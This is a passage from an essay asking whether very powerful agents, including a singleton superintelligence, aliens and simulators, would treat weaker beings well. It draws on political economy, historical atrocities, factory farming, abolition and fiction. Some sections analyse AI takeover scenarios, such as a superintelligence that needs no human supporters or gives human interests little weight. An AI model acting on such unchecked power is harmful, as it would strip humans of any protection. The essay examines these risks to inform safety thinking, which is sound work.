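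Some well-known findings failed when other researchers tried to repeat them. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power over someone were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backward to others, as if power had made them forget other people's point of view. According to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalog of replications, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) found no evidence of this effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) found mixed results, compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

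*Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment with 295 people instead of 113. The original experiment found that power over others and freedom from others' influence both made people bolder but had opposite effects on stereotyping. The boldness result did not replicate, while the difference in stereotyping partly replicated but was much smaller.

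A more basic problem is that many experiments ask people to remember having power instead of giving them any. In two of the three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, standard methods of this kind did not even make people feel more powerful. This is a good reason to prefer experiments like the Swiss ones, in which leaders controlled real money.

Power probably makes people bolder, but whether it makes them worse seems to depend on who they are, what they stand to gain and who is watching.

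### The wrong people and the missing penalties

Even if power changed nobody, powerful people could be worse than average because of how they gained power. Suppose 100 people compete for a throne, and ten of them are ruthless. If each ruthless person is five times as likely to win as each of the other 90, there is a 36% chance that the winner is ruthless. People who like to dominate others seem to be more common among managers than in the general population, and they tend to cheat more, whether or not they have power.

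The bias depends on how people win power. Ruthlessness is a big advantage if they win it by killing their rivals, but it may be a disadvantage if they have to persuade thousands of people who know them well.

The best evidence of how people behave without penalties comes from parking tickets. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines, and in five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. Then the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic plates. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) report in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* that violations fell by about 98%. The drop came within weeks, too quickly for the diplomats to have become more honest or to have all been replaced by people who were, so the new penalty probably caused it.

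However, when nobody could punish them, diplomats from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid parking tickets, while those from Kuwait averaged about 250 each per year. Removing the penalties affected only diplomats who already wanted to park illegally. This illustrates, on a small scale, the difference between instrumental and intrinsic benevolence.

### The bandit who stays

A selfish ruler whom nobody can punish might still treat people tolerably well because he lives off their work. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) used this idea to explain why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who passed through and robbed them. Olson called the warlord a "stationary" bandit, who planned to take from the same people again the next year and so wanted them to have something left to take.

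Suppose a country's output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share that the ruler takes. If he takes nothing, people produce 100. If they expect him to take everything, they see no point in working and produce nothing. The ruler's income is

*t* × 100(1 − *t*)

which is highest when *t* is 0.5. Output is then 50, of which the ruler gets 25 and his subjects keep 25. If he took 40% or 60%, he would get only 24.

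A roving bandit takes everything people have produced because he will not be there to take more later. A ruler who expects to lose power soon may do the same. Suppose people produce 50 units a year, but never produce again after someone takes everything. A ruler can take all 50 once, or take 25 this year and in every later year that he is still in power. If his chance of staying in power each year is *s*, taking half gives him 25/(1 − *s*) on average, which is more than 50 only if *s* is above one half.

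A stationary bandit also has a reason to provide some public goods. If a road would raise output by 10, he would get 5 of that in tax, so he will build it if it costs less than 5. But he won't build it if it costs 6, even though the country would be better off with it. Olson's stationary bandit is far better for his subjects than a roving one, but he leaves them with a quarter of what they could have had.

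All of this restraint depends on the ruler needing people who work harder when they can keep more. Now suppose machines do the work and produce 100 however much people keep. The ruler's income is 100*t*, which is highest when *t* is 1, so he takes everything.

People might still produce a little that the ruler could tax, but they also take up land and energy. If the people in a valley pay 25 a year in tax, and machines there could produce 200, a selfish ruler loses 175 a year by letting the people stay. Something like this happened to horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors had made the animals not worth feeding, even though farmers hadn't come to hate them.

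Oil is the closest thing today to income without workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over time and did not find that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Oil is also an imperfect test, because even the richest oil state needs soldiers, police and engineers.

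### The people a ruler needs

No human ruler governs alone. David Hume noticed that an emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to persuade his guards to follow him. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues (2003) turned this idea into a general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival*. They assume that rulers mainly want to stay in power and that each needs the support of a particular group, the "winning coalition". This group may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship or close to half the voters in a democracy.

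Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars to spend on keeping supporters happy. He can divide it among them or spend it on clean water that is worth $300 to every citizen. If his supporters are a thousand officers, each would get a million dollars and would rather have the cash. If they are ten million voters, each would get only $100 and would rather have the water. A selfish ruler therefore provides clean water if he needs ten million supporters and bribes if he needs a thousand.

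A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal if the ruler can choose its members from a large pool. An officer who helps to overthrow the dictator has no guarantee of a place in the next regime if the new ruler needs only a thousand supporters and can pick them from ten million people. Rather than risk losing everything, he stays loyal to the dictator who pays him now.

Olson's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose the members of a ruling group also have jobs and want to maximize their total income from taxes and work. If their jobs bring in a fifth of the country's income, their best tax rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. If their jobs bring in half of it, their best rate is zero, because they would lose more from lower output than they would gain from taxing everyone else.

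The theory explains how the same person can rule well in one place and terribly in another. King Leopold II ruled well in Belgium, where he needed broad support, and terribly in the Congo, where he needed only a small force. The statistical evidence is weaker. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the method used to separate coalition size from other features of democracy was faulty, and that most of the results disappeared without it. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues ran new tests and maintained that many of their findings held.

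Under the theory, rulers have a reason to help anyone outside the coalition only when they can't benefit their supporters without benefiting others too. Clean water in the capital helps everyone who lives there, but it does nothing for people in another country, or for animals. If machines could replace soldiers, police and officials, a dictator might need no human supporters, and the theory would then give him no reason to provide clean water for anyone.

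### Agents that are not primates

All the evidence that power changes those who hold it comes from humans. Much of it concerns emotion, and in the Swiss experiments a hormone made the effect stronger. We have no particular reason to expect an agent without hormones or moods to react the same way. Simulators who evolved on another world might also react differently. Our own descendants are more worrying because they might inherit our reactions to power, though they might also be able to edit them out.

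One kind of corruption could affect any agent that learns from others. A dictator's subordinates learn to flatter him and hide bad news, so he makes worse decisions even if his goals stay the same. A superintelligence might see through the flattery, but if it relied on people to tell it what they wanted, it could still be misled once they were afraid of it.

The idea that the wrong agents gain power applies to machines as well as living things. If several machines or civilizations compete for control, those that care most about winning and least about how they win have an advantage. This challenges Cannon's argument that destructive weapons remove the ruthless. The two effects could both be real if ruthlessness helps an agent win power and then makes it more likely to destroy itself. But selection can also favor kindness. People bred dogs to be friendly, and AI developers can reject versions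 of a system that behave badly, if they can identify them.

The loss of penalties carries over most easily to posthumans and superintelligence, because it requires only that nobody can punish the agent, which is true of a singleton by definition. Needing a coalition restrained Bueno de Mesquita's dictator, and needing taxpayers restrained Olson's bandit. A singleton doesn't need a coalition, and if machines do the work, it doesn't need taxpayers either.

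But what an agent does with unchecked power depends on what it wants. One that cares about others for their own sake will go on caring, like the Norwegian diplomats who parked legally when nobody could fine them. The argument from unchecked power therefore gives us no reason to think that a superintelligence designed to care about us would stop. It does caution us against concluding that a powerful agent cares about us just because it treated us well while it still needed us.

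Checks can be useful even when a ruler has good intentions. Acton thought killing from religious motives was morally worse than killing from private or political ones, because "what ought to save, destroys." The popes who set up the Inquisition may have sincerely believed they were saving souls. If so, more compassion might only have made them more determined to save people from hell, but a court that could overrule them would have saved lives whatever they believed.

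## What historical and fictional cases show

People who doubt that very powerful beings would be kind usually cite the Inquisition, the conquest of the Americas, the dictatorships of the twentieth century and the way humans treat animals. In each case the strong harmed those who could not stop them. A superintelligence or a superhuman civilization would be stronger still, so the doubters expect it to do at least as much harm.

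Such a list leaves out the cases where nothing happened. Shipwrecks show that ships can sink, but estimating the risk of a voyage also requires counting the ships that arrived. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to perhaps 200 people with bows and arrows. India claims the island and has nuclear weapons, yet it forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometers of the shore. Few history books mention this, because little happens when a strong country leaves a weak people alone.

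A case is evidence about a superintelligence only if the cause of the harm would also apply to it. If power alone caused the harm, we should worry about anything powerful, but if the cause was a shortage, a belief or the absence of a court, we should worry about agents that face the same shortage, hold the same belief or answer to no court.

### Conquest

In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against trying to contact aliens. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) quotes him as saying that a visit would probably go like Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans." He imagined nomads in massive ships who had used up their own planet and were looking for others to conquer. He was still making the comparison in 2016, in a film described in The Christian Science Monitor's *If aliens call, should we answer?*

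George Michael, who taught at the US Air War College, gave three objections to the analogy between alien contact and the Spanish conquest of the Americas in Skeptic (2011). Disease, rather than a plan of conquest, killed most of the Native Americans. The Spaniards wanted gold and land, which were scarce, while aliens able to cross interstellar space could find hydrogen almost anywhere and minerals much closer to home. And the Spaniards were not far ahead of the Native Americans in technology, so we can learn little from their behavior about a civilization millions of years ahead of ours.

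Disease caused most of the deaths in the Americas. By one estimate, about 60 million people lived there in 1492, and the population had fallen by around 90% by 1600. But on Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first colony, the population had fallen from perhaps several hundred thousand to about 26,000 by 1514, four years before the island's first recorded smallpox epidemic. Earlier infections may have contributed, but so did forced labor in the gold mines, hunger and massacres. People whom the colonists had worked to exhaustion were also less likely to survive disease.

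The Spaniards harmed people for gold, and they could do it because nobody nearby would punish them. In 1542 King Charles, influenced by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, banned the enslavement of Native Americans and began to phase out the grants that gave colonists forced labor. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the new laws, and Charles withdrew the part they hated most. Some people at the center of the empire were compassionate, but they couldn't control armed colonists across an ocean.

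Michael's point about scarcity is a good answer to Hawking, because nobody would cross the galaxy for iron. In *Perspectives on SETI and Aliens*, the novelist and scientist David Brin (2010) added that looters have had plenty of time to come without an invitation from us, since Earth has been attractive real estate ever since it acquired an oxygen atmosphere, about a billion years ago by his reckoning.

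However, both points depend on distance. For a superintelligence built on Earth, the nearest iron, water and energy would be ours. It could find more in the asteroids, but if acquiring resources served its goal, it would have a reason to take ours too. Simulators, by contrast, made everything we have, so they can't be short of it, and the conquest of Peru provides almost no evidence about them.

A large technological gap between us and aliens could help or hurt us. Aliens far ahead of us would have no reason to fear us, which removes one motive for attacking, but they would also lose nothing by doing so. Michael notes that the physicist Michio Kaku compares our position to that of ants, and thinks the main danger to ants is that people will pave over them because they are in the way.

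Hawking said that we need only look at ourselves to see how intelligent life might turn out, and the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) gives a reason to take this seriously in *Too Damned Quiet?*. Life anywhere has presumably evolved to compete for resources that are sometimes scarce, so a species that controls a lot of them has probably kept a strong urge to survive and reproduce. This applies to evolved aliens and our own descendants, but it applies to a machine only if its goal or training gives it a similar urge.

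Brin thinks altruism is rare in nature and self-restraint among the powerful is a recent and tentative value of the modern West. He calls it wishful to project that value onto every species that travels between stars. But he is just as impatient with Hawking and everyone else who says what aliens would "of course" do, since nobody has any data about them.

### Mass killing by states

The worst dictators of the twentieth century had far more control over their subjects than the Spaniards had over Peru. The historian Timothy Snyder estimated in *Hitler vs. Stalin* (2011) that the Germans under Hitler deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants, including nearly 6 million Jews, and that the Soviets under Stalin deliberately killed about 6 million. Including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps raises these figures to about 12 million and 9 million. Many earlier estimates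 for Stalin were 20 million or more. They fell after the Soviet archives opened, though the archives recorded 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone.

Estimates of how many people died under Mao's rule in China differ by tens of millions. Most of the deaths came in the famine of 1959 to 1961, after the government forced farmers into communes. Some demographers put the toll as low as 15 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million, of whom he thought about 2.5 million had been beaten to death, tortured to death or executed.

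Part of the disagreement is about what counts as killing. The political scientist R. J. Rummel first estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mostly by adding 38 million deaths in Mao's famine and 50 million under colonial rule. He concluded that "Power kills; absolute power kills absolutely," a stronger version of Acton's claim. Critics complained that he relied on secondhand figures of very uneven quality.

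Rummel was right that democracies have killed far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships have. But most dictators don't commit mass murder either, so unchecked power seems to make mass killing possible without making it likely. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project, a new mass killing begins in only one or two countries in a typical year, while dozens of countries have rulers whom no court or election can remove.

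Mass killing doesn't require absolute power, either. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a yearly count of deaths in organized violence, recorded about 76,500 deaths in 2025 from deliberate attacks on civilians, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. This was mainly due to the massacres reported after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The force was fighting a civil war and was far from ruling unopposed, but it only needed to be stronger than the people in the city to kill them.

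Much of the harm in Nazi Germany came from ideology. The Nazis spent trains and soldiers on murdering Jews while they were losing a war, so neither scarcity nor self-interest explains it. Like the Nazis, a superintelligence with a strange goal would pursue it no matter how much it harmed its victims, but it would not need to hate them. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to hunt down a particular group of people, or to make anyone suffer before they die.

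Bad information caused much of the harm in China's famine under Mao. Local officials feared their superiors and reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took its share of grain based on those reports and kept exporting food while farmers starved. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press would have exposed such a famine early. A superintelligence could count the grain itself, so it would be less likely to starve people by mistake. But Mao did receive some accurate reports and punished the defense minister who criticized his policy, and better information doesn't help people if their ruler doesn't care what it shows.

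Hitler and Stalin also needed people to drive the trains, guard the camps and keep the lists, and some of those people refused, stalled or hid the victims. A superintelligence with machines to do this work would not face even this limited resistance.

### The animals we farm

Humans and chickens are much further apart than Spaniards and Incas, so farming may be the closest parallel we have. Humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, about ten per person, most of them chickens. A chicken raised for meat usually lives for six or seven weeks. Farmed fish are harder to count because statistics record them by weight, but one estimate for 2019 was between 78 and 171 billion. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live in factory farms.

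People do this because they like cheap meat, and crowding animals together lowers the cost. Almost none of it is cruelty for its own sake. The animals cannot bargain, vote, sue or fight back. Hunger explains less than it used to, since most people in rich countries could eat well without factory farms. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, 49% of American adults said they would support a ban on factory farms, yet only a few percent of Americans are vegetarians. Nearly as many supported a ban on slaughterhouses, so I would not take the answers literally.

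Joshua Fox used horses to illustrate the limits of instrumental benevolence. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggested Fox's view was too narrow.

Cannon was right that the animal advocacy movement matters. Its members work for creatures that will never repay them, which is good evidence that intrinsic benevolence can extend across a very large gap in power. But Fox was talking about kindness that depends on rewards and punishments. The movement exists because that kind of kindness fails animals such as chickens, which can't reward us for treating them well or punish us for treating them badly.

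Both concern for farmed chickens and the harm done to them have grown since 2010. The European Union's ban on the barest cages for laying hens took effect in 2012, and many large food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Over the same period, the number of chickens slaughtered each year rose from under 60 billion to over 75 billion.

This case shows that decent people, with no ill will, can do enormous harm to beings whose interests they count for little and who cannot object. A superintelligence would probably have no reason to eat us, but if it gave our interests only a small weight, it might do similar harm whenever harming us was slightly easier than not harming us. Simulators might too, if misery in their simulations was a side effect of something they wanted.

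### The abolition of slavery

The best historical case on the other side is abolition. European and American traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to the Americas, and nearly 2 million died on the way. Britain, one of the largest carriers, banned its own trade in 1807 and then used its navy to stop other countries' ships. By the 1860s it had captured around 1,600 of them and freed about 150,000 people. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain almost 2% of its national income every year for 60 years.

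Some historians have looked for a selfish motive behind Britain's ban on the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so Britain had little to lose. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament passed the ban. If Drescher is right, a great power gave up a profitable trade because enough of its citizens thought it was wrong.

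But the victims had some power that chickens lack. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, wrote a bestseller about it. Enslaved people in Haiti defeated the French army and founded a state in 1804. Up to 60,000 joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire less than two years later. It paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

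Abolition shows that powerful people can come to care about those they exploit and accept large losses to stop. But this can take a long time, and British ships had carried enslaved people for well over two centuries before Britain banned the trade. The reformers could succeed because they were able to challenge the slave owners in elections, newspapers and courts. A singleton that began with the slave owners' values and allowed no opposition might never have had an abolitionist movement.

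### Is violence declining?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that abolition was part of a much wider decline in violence. Homicide rates in western Europe fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about one. Governments stopped torturing people to death in public. After 1945, the great powers stopped fighting each other directly, beginning a period historians call the Long Peace. If people became less violent while becoming far more powerful, perhaps their descendants will continue the trend.

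The mathematician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb disputed the part about war. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that had each killed more than 3,000 people. They included the killings under Stalin and Mao to match earlier work. Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses. They think the usual figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. So they treated each toll as a range and checked that their results held when they changed or removed some of the data.

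Their main point is that a few enormous wars do most of the killing, and these are so rare that a long gap between them means little. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars strike at random, the chance of 60 quiet years is

*e*^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52

even if the world has not become any safer. Adjusting every toll for the growth of the world's population makes more of the old wars count as huge, which shortens the average wait to 35 years and lowers the chance to about 18%. That is still too high to rule out luck. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data neither support nor refute a change. They also estimated that the true average toll of a large conflict is at least one and a half times the average in the records, because the worst wars that could happen mostly haven't happened yet.

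Pinker had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He says his book describes what has happened since 1945 and does not predict that major wars are over. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation because other things changed as well: conquest of territory almost vanished, conscription shrank, and rich democracies stopped planning wars against each other. He also says that the chance of war could have fallen while the damage from the worst possible war rose. And he points out that slavery, torture and cruelty to animals follow quite different statistics from war, and that nobody expects slave auctions, for example, to return suddenly and at random.

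This last reply is his best. A single war can undo decades of progress in the figures for war deaths, but not the abolition of slavery. (The International Labour Organization and its partners counted 50 million people in "modern slavery" in 2021, but this includes 22 million in forced marriages, and no country now defends owning people as a legal right.)

The dispute about war has since narrowed but not ended. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but that war in general may not have. It finds that international norms and laws have changed how governments talk about war more than whether they fight. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) examines wars among the great powers of western Europe since 1495 and finds a lasting decline that began well before 1945, so nuclear weapons can't be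 the whole explanation. It also warns against extending this result to the rest of the world. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who doubted that war was in decline, said in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that the world would have to avoid another very large war for 70 to 75 more years before we could be confident that the underlying rate had changed. In *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), 16 scholars debate the question.

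Recent events have not supported the optimists' case. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Protothema's *Are we living in the worst era in human history* (2025) quotes Pinker as saying that the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia, Sudan and Gaza had "erased 30 years of progress", though he thought things were still better than in the 1950s through the 1980s. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or about 3 per 100,000, compared with over 500 per 100,000 a year during the Second World War.

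Wars between states could still become much worse. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in wars from 1946 to 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier the next year as to become ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states showed no such tendency. Half of the wars between states since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed over 16 million.

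If Pinker is right that violence has declined, whether that should reassure us about a superintelligence depends on the cause. He credits strong governments, which punish violence, and trade, which makes other people worth more alive than dead. Neither would restrain an agent that nobody could punish and that needed nothing from anyone. He also credits wider sympathy and Singer's escalator of reason, which might restrain such an agent. The decline in homicide is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because police and courts probably explain much of it. The abolition of slavery is better evidence, because the people who had to change were the ones in charge of the law.

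Power does not seem to have had one steady effect over human history either. According to *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, violence was probably low or moderate in deep prehistory, rose sharply when people settled in larger, more complex societies, and fell again as states and modern institutions became established. If so, someone who extended the trend while violence was rising would have wrongly predicted that it would keep rising.

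### Stories as evidence

Most of the superintelligences that people can picture come from novels and films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to people who cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the events had happened. Historians can misread their evidence, but they are at least working from real events, while a screenwriter chooses how the story ends. Yudkowsky thought that stories distort the thinking even of people who don't believe them. Someone who insists that AI won't be like *The Matrix* is still starting from the film, and may never consider the many possibilities that nobody has filmed.

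Good stories are also full of detail, which makes them seem more plausible even though each added detail makes them less probable. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the whole plot has about a 3% chance of happening. Writers also need conflict, and there is little of it in a story where a machine quietly kills everyone in an afternoon or quietly looks after everyone for a thousand years.

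Brin, who writes science fiction, defends it as a library of thought experiments, and says that anyone planning for contact with aliens would have little else to consult. That defense is reasonable if we use stories the way philosophers use imaginary cases, to show that a scenario is coherent or to reveal an assumption we didn't know we were making. But stories can't show how often such things happen, even when many of them share the same plot.

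Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is about AM, a military supercomputer that has killed all of humanity except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. AM gains nothing by this. It hates humans because they gave it a mind and then left it trapped in a machine with nothing to do but wage war. The story describes a coherent agent with immense power and no interest in kindness, which challenges the view that such an agent is inconceivable. But the story depends on AM having a very human sense of grievance. An indifferent machine would have killed the last five people too, and a designer would have to make an unusual choice or mistake to produce one that cared enough about humans to torment them.

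In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations destroy any other they detect because trusting it is too dangerous, even if they bear it no malice. Kent had worked out a similar scenario in 2005 without a story, and he admitted that it might be wrong. We can assess the reasoning without the novel, and the novel's success doesn't make it more likely to be right. The scenario also requires rivals who fear each other, so it gives no reason for a singleton to attack anyone, or for simulators to harm people who cannot reach them.

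Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are the best-known picture of superintelligence that turns out well. Machines called Minds run an interstellar society in which nobody is poor or has to work, and people live more or less as they like. The Minds could easily rule or kill the humans, but they mostly enjoy having them around. This picture seems coherent, and if it is, great power doesn't have to lead to cruelty.

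However, Banks built conditions into this world that make benevolence easier. The Culture has no scarcity, so supporting humans takes almost none of the Minds' resources. The many Minds are also roughly equal in power and care what the others think of them. In *Excession* (1996), the other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. The Minds' benevolence may therefore depend on abundance and peer pressure as much as on their intelligence. Their benevolence also has limits. The Culture chooses to fight a war against a religious empire, and the war kills over 850 billion sentient beings.

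In *Surface Detail* (2010), several civilizations are advanced enough to copy a person's mind into a computer when the body dies, and some use this to build hells where they torture the dead for their sins. The Culture is appalled. Those who run the hells have no shortage of resources and feel no special hatred, and many believe that the threat of damnation keeps the living honest. Anyone who expects our simulators to be kind because they are advanced needs a reason to think such civilizations would be rare.

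## Whether harmful powers are destroyed or held in check

In *Surface Detail*, the civilizations that torture the dead have survived long enough to become very advanced. Cannon would expect few real civilizations like these to survive that long, because he thinks powers whose compassion lags behind their weapons usually destroy themselves first. Simple arithmetic shows how large a difference in survival his argument needs.

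### How survival changes the odds

Suppose 100 civilizations learn to build weapons that could destroy them, and 20 are benevolent and 80 are harmful. If half of the benevolent ones and 5% of the harmful ones survive, ten benevolent and four harmful civilizations remain. The survivors are then 71% benevolent, even though no civilization became kinder.

Now suppose a quarter of the harmful civilizations become singletons. A ruler without rivals faces no risk of someone else starting a war, so assume 40% of these survive. Then eight of the 20 singletons survive, along with three of the other 60 harmful civilizations, and the benevolent share of survivors falls to 48%.

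These numbers are only illustrations, and small changes to them matter a lot:

| What changes from the first example | Benevolent share of survivors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% |
| A quarter of the harmful become singletons | 48% |
| Half of the harmful become singletons | 36% |
| 20% of the harmful survive instead of 5% | 38% |
| Only 5% of civilizations are benevolent to begin with | 34% |

Whether most survivors are benevolent depends on how common benevolence was at the start and how much likelier benevolent civilizations are than harmful ones to survive. If there are four harmful civilizations for every benevolent one, the benevolent must be more than four times as likely to survive to end up in the majority. Harmful civilizations can therefore remain the majority even if they usually destroy themselves. At the same starting ratio, if 95% of harmful civilizations and 90% of benevolent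 ones die out, two-thirds of the survivors are harmful.

Cannon's history of weapons is a good reason to expect many civilizations to die, but a weaker reason to expect cruel ones to die much more often than kind ones. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some if science continues under our present institutions. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone. A kind civilization of ten billion people would probably have a few such groups too, and one with a recipe for ruin would be enough to destroy it.

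Luck also matters. Nielsen points out that the danger of a technology depends on what came before it; for example, it matters whether a missile shield arrives before or after the missiles. For some recipes, the only defense may be to suppress the research that leads to them. If so, the civilizations that survive would be those good at suppressing research, and a police state might do that better than a free and compassionate society.

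The least certain number in the model is the 40% for singletons, since it depends on how long an entrenched power can last.

### What the survivors have in common

Some astronomers make the same argument about aliens. When Hawking warned against contacting them, Jill Tarter, a former director of the Center for SETI Research, replied that a society advanced enough to reach Earth would have outgrown its aggression (HuffPost, *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI*). In a published conversation between the writers Gilster and Cooper, one of them called it "facile at best" to infer that aliens who have survived this long must be peaceful. They also raised the possibility of xenophobic civilizations. Such a civilization could remain at peace internally for a million years and still attack any outsiders it met.

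The model can't rule this out, as a different division of the 100 civilizations shows. In this version, 20 are kind to everyone, 30 are peaceful among themselves but indifferent to outsiders, and 50 are reckless. The kind and the indifferent are equally likely to avoid destroying themselves, so half of each survive, compared with 5% of the reckless. About 91% of the survivors are then peaceful among themselves, but only 36% are kind to everyone. The ratio of indifferent to kind civilizations remains three to two.

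So weapons select for restraint among those who could destroy each other. They would also select for kindness to outsiders if restraint and kindness usually went together, as they might if both came from a general dislike of violence. But humans are often peaceful at home and violent abroad, and the people who run factory farms rarely attack their neighbors.

Other dangers select for other traits, such as slow growth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use*, calculate what happens if human energy use keeps growing by about 2% a year. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, whatever its source. By about 2400 we would either warm the planet by some 12°C or have to cover an unreasonably large part of it with solar collectors. They think this supports the "sustainability solution", which explains why we see no aliens by proposing that fast-growing civilizations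 collapse and the ones that last grow slowly.

Baum and colleagues think such survivors would be less likely to harm us, since they must already know how to live sustainably. They also suspect that uncooperative civilizations tend to have shorter lives. But a greedy civilization could also survive a limit on growth if it were patient. They describe one such exception, a "maximally expansive" civilization that spreads as fast as it sustainably can and wants everything it can safely use. It would probably consume Earth's resources and destroy us if we got in the way.

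Even a civilization that valued other civilizations for their own sake might attack us. Baum and colleagues imagine one that sees us expanding quickly, concludes that we will eventually destroy others, and doubts that we can change. It might strike early, before we spread to more planets and became harder to destroy.

### Deterrence between the stars

If aliens don't destroy themselves, perhaps they hold each other in check. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the logic of the Cold War to them. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, which discourages a nuclear attack because the victim could still destroy the attacker.) An attacker that wants to eliminate a potential threat needs four things to go right. It must identify everything important, hit it hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. If it is 95% sure of each,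 the chance that someone punishes it is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

and if it is only 90% sure of each, the chance is about 34%.

This treats the four as independent. If a single mistake, such as badly underestimating the victim's technology, would ruin all four, the first figure could be as low as 5%. Still, Korhonen gives good reasons to doubt that an attacker could be 95% sure of anything. Even if the galaxy had a million evenly spread civilizations, they would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, because the signal and the weapons would each take at least 200 years to travel. By then the victim might have moved into space, or it might be a decoy that a stronger civilization had built to lure out aggressors.

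The damage from retaliation could be enormous. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half of Korhonen's estimate for the combined energy of the world's nuclear weapons. A few survivors could also eventually rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, could become seven billion in just over 700 years. It would take about 1,400 years, but the difference hardly matters to a civilization that hopes to last for millions of years.

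Deterrence works best for those who can hit back, and humans can't yet hit back against aliens. Korhonen compares any hostile aliens to the United States during its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet bomb in 1949. The comparison is mildly encouraging, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Moral objections were part of the reason, but it also lacked the forces to be sure of winning. As late as 1954, a military study group suggested provoking a war before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten America.

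He does not claim to cover attacks from ideology or carelessness, and he admits that some civilizations may be practically invulnerable. He thinks those would have little reason to attack, because their victims could never threaten them and they would already have plenty of resources. Invulnerability would remove fear as a motive, but an invulnerable civilization that wanted to expand as far as possible could still want our sun.

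Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, uses these ideas to reach a much stronger conclusion, that hostile civilizations are a "rare statistical anomaly". Borisenko argues that a planet that settles other stars soon loses control of the settlers, who become able to destroy it, so it must find a way to live with them without ruling them. Civilizations that cooperate can also defend one another, while a hostile one faces them all alone. The cooperators don't need standing armies, because attacks between stars take so long that they can build weapons after an aggressor reveals itself. Borisenko concludes that cooperation spreads over time, much as a useful gene spreads through a population.

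Like George Michael, Borisenko answers Hawking's comparison with colonization by arguing that raw materials aren't worth a trip between stars.

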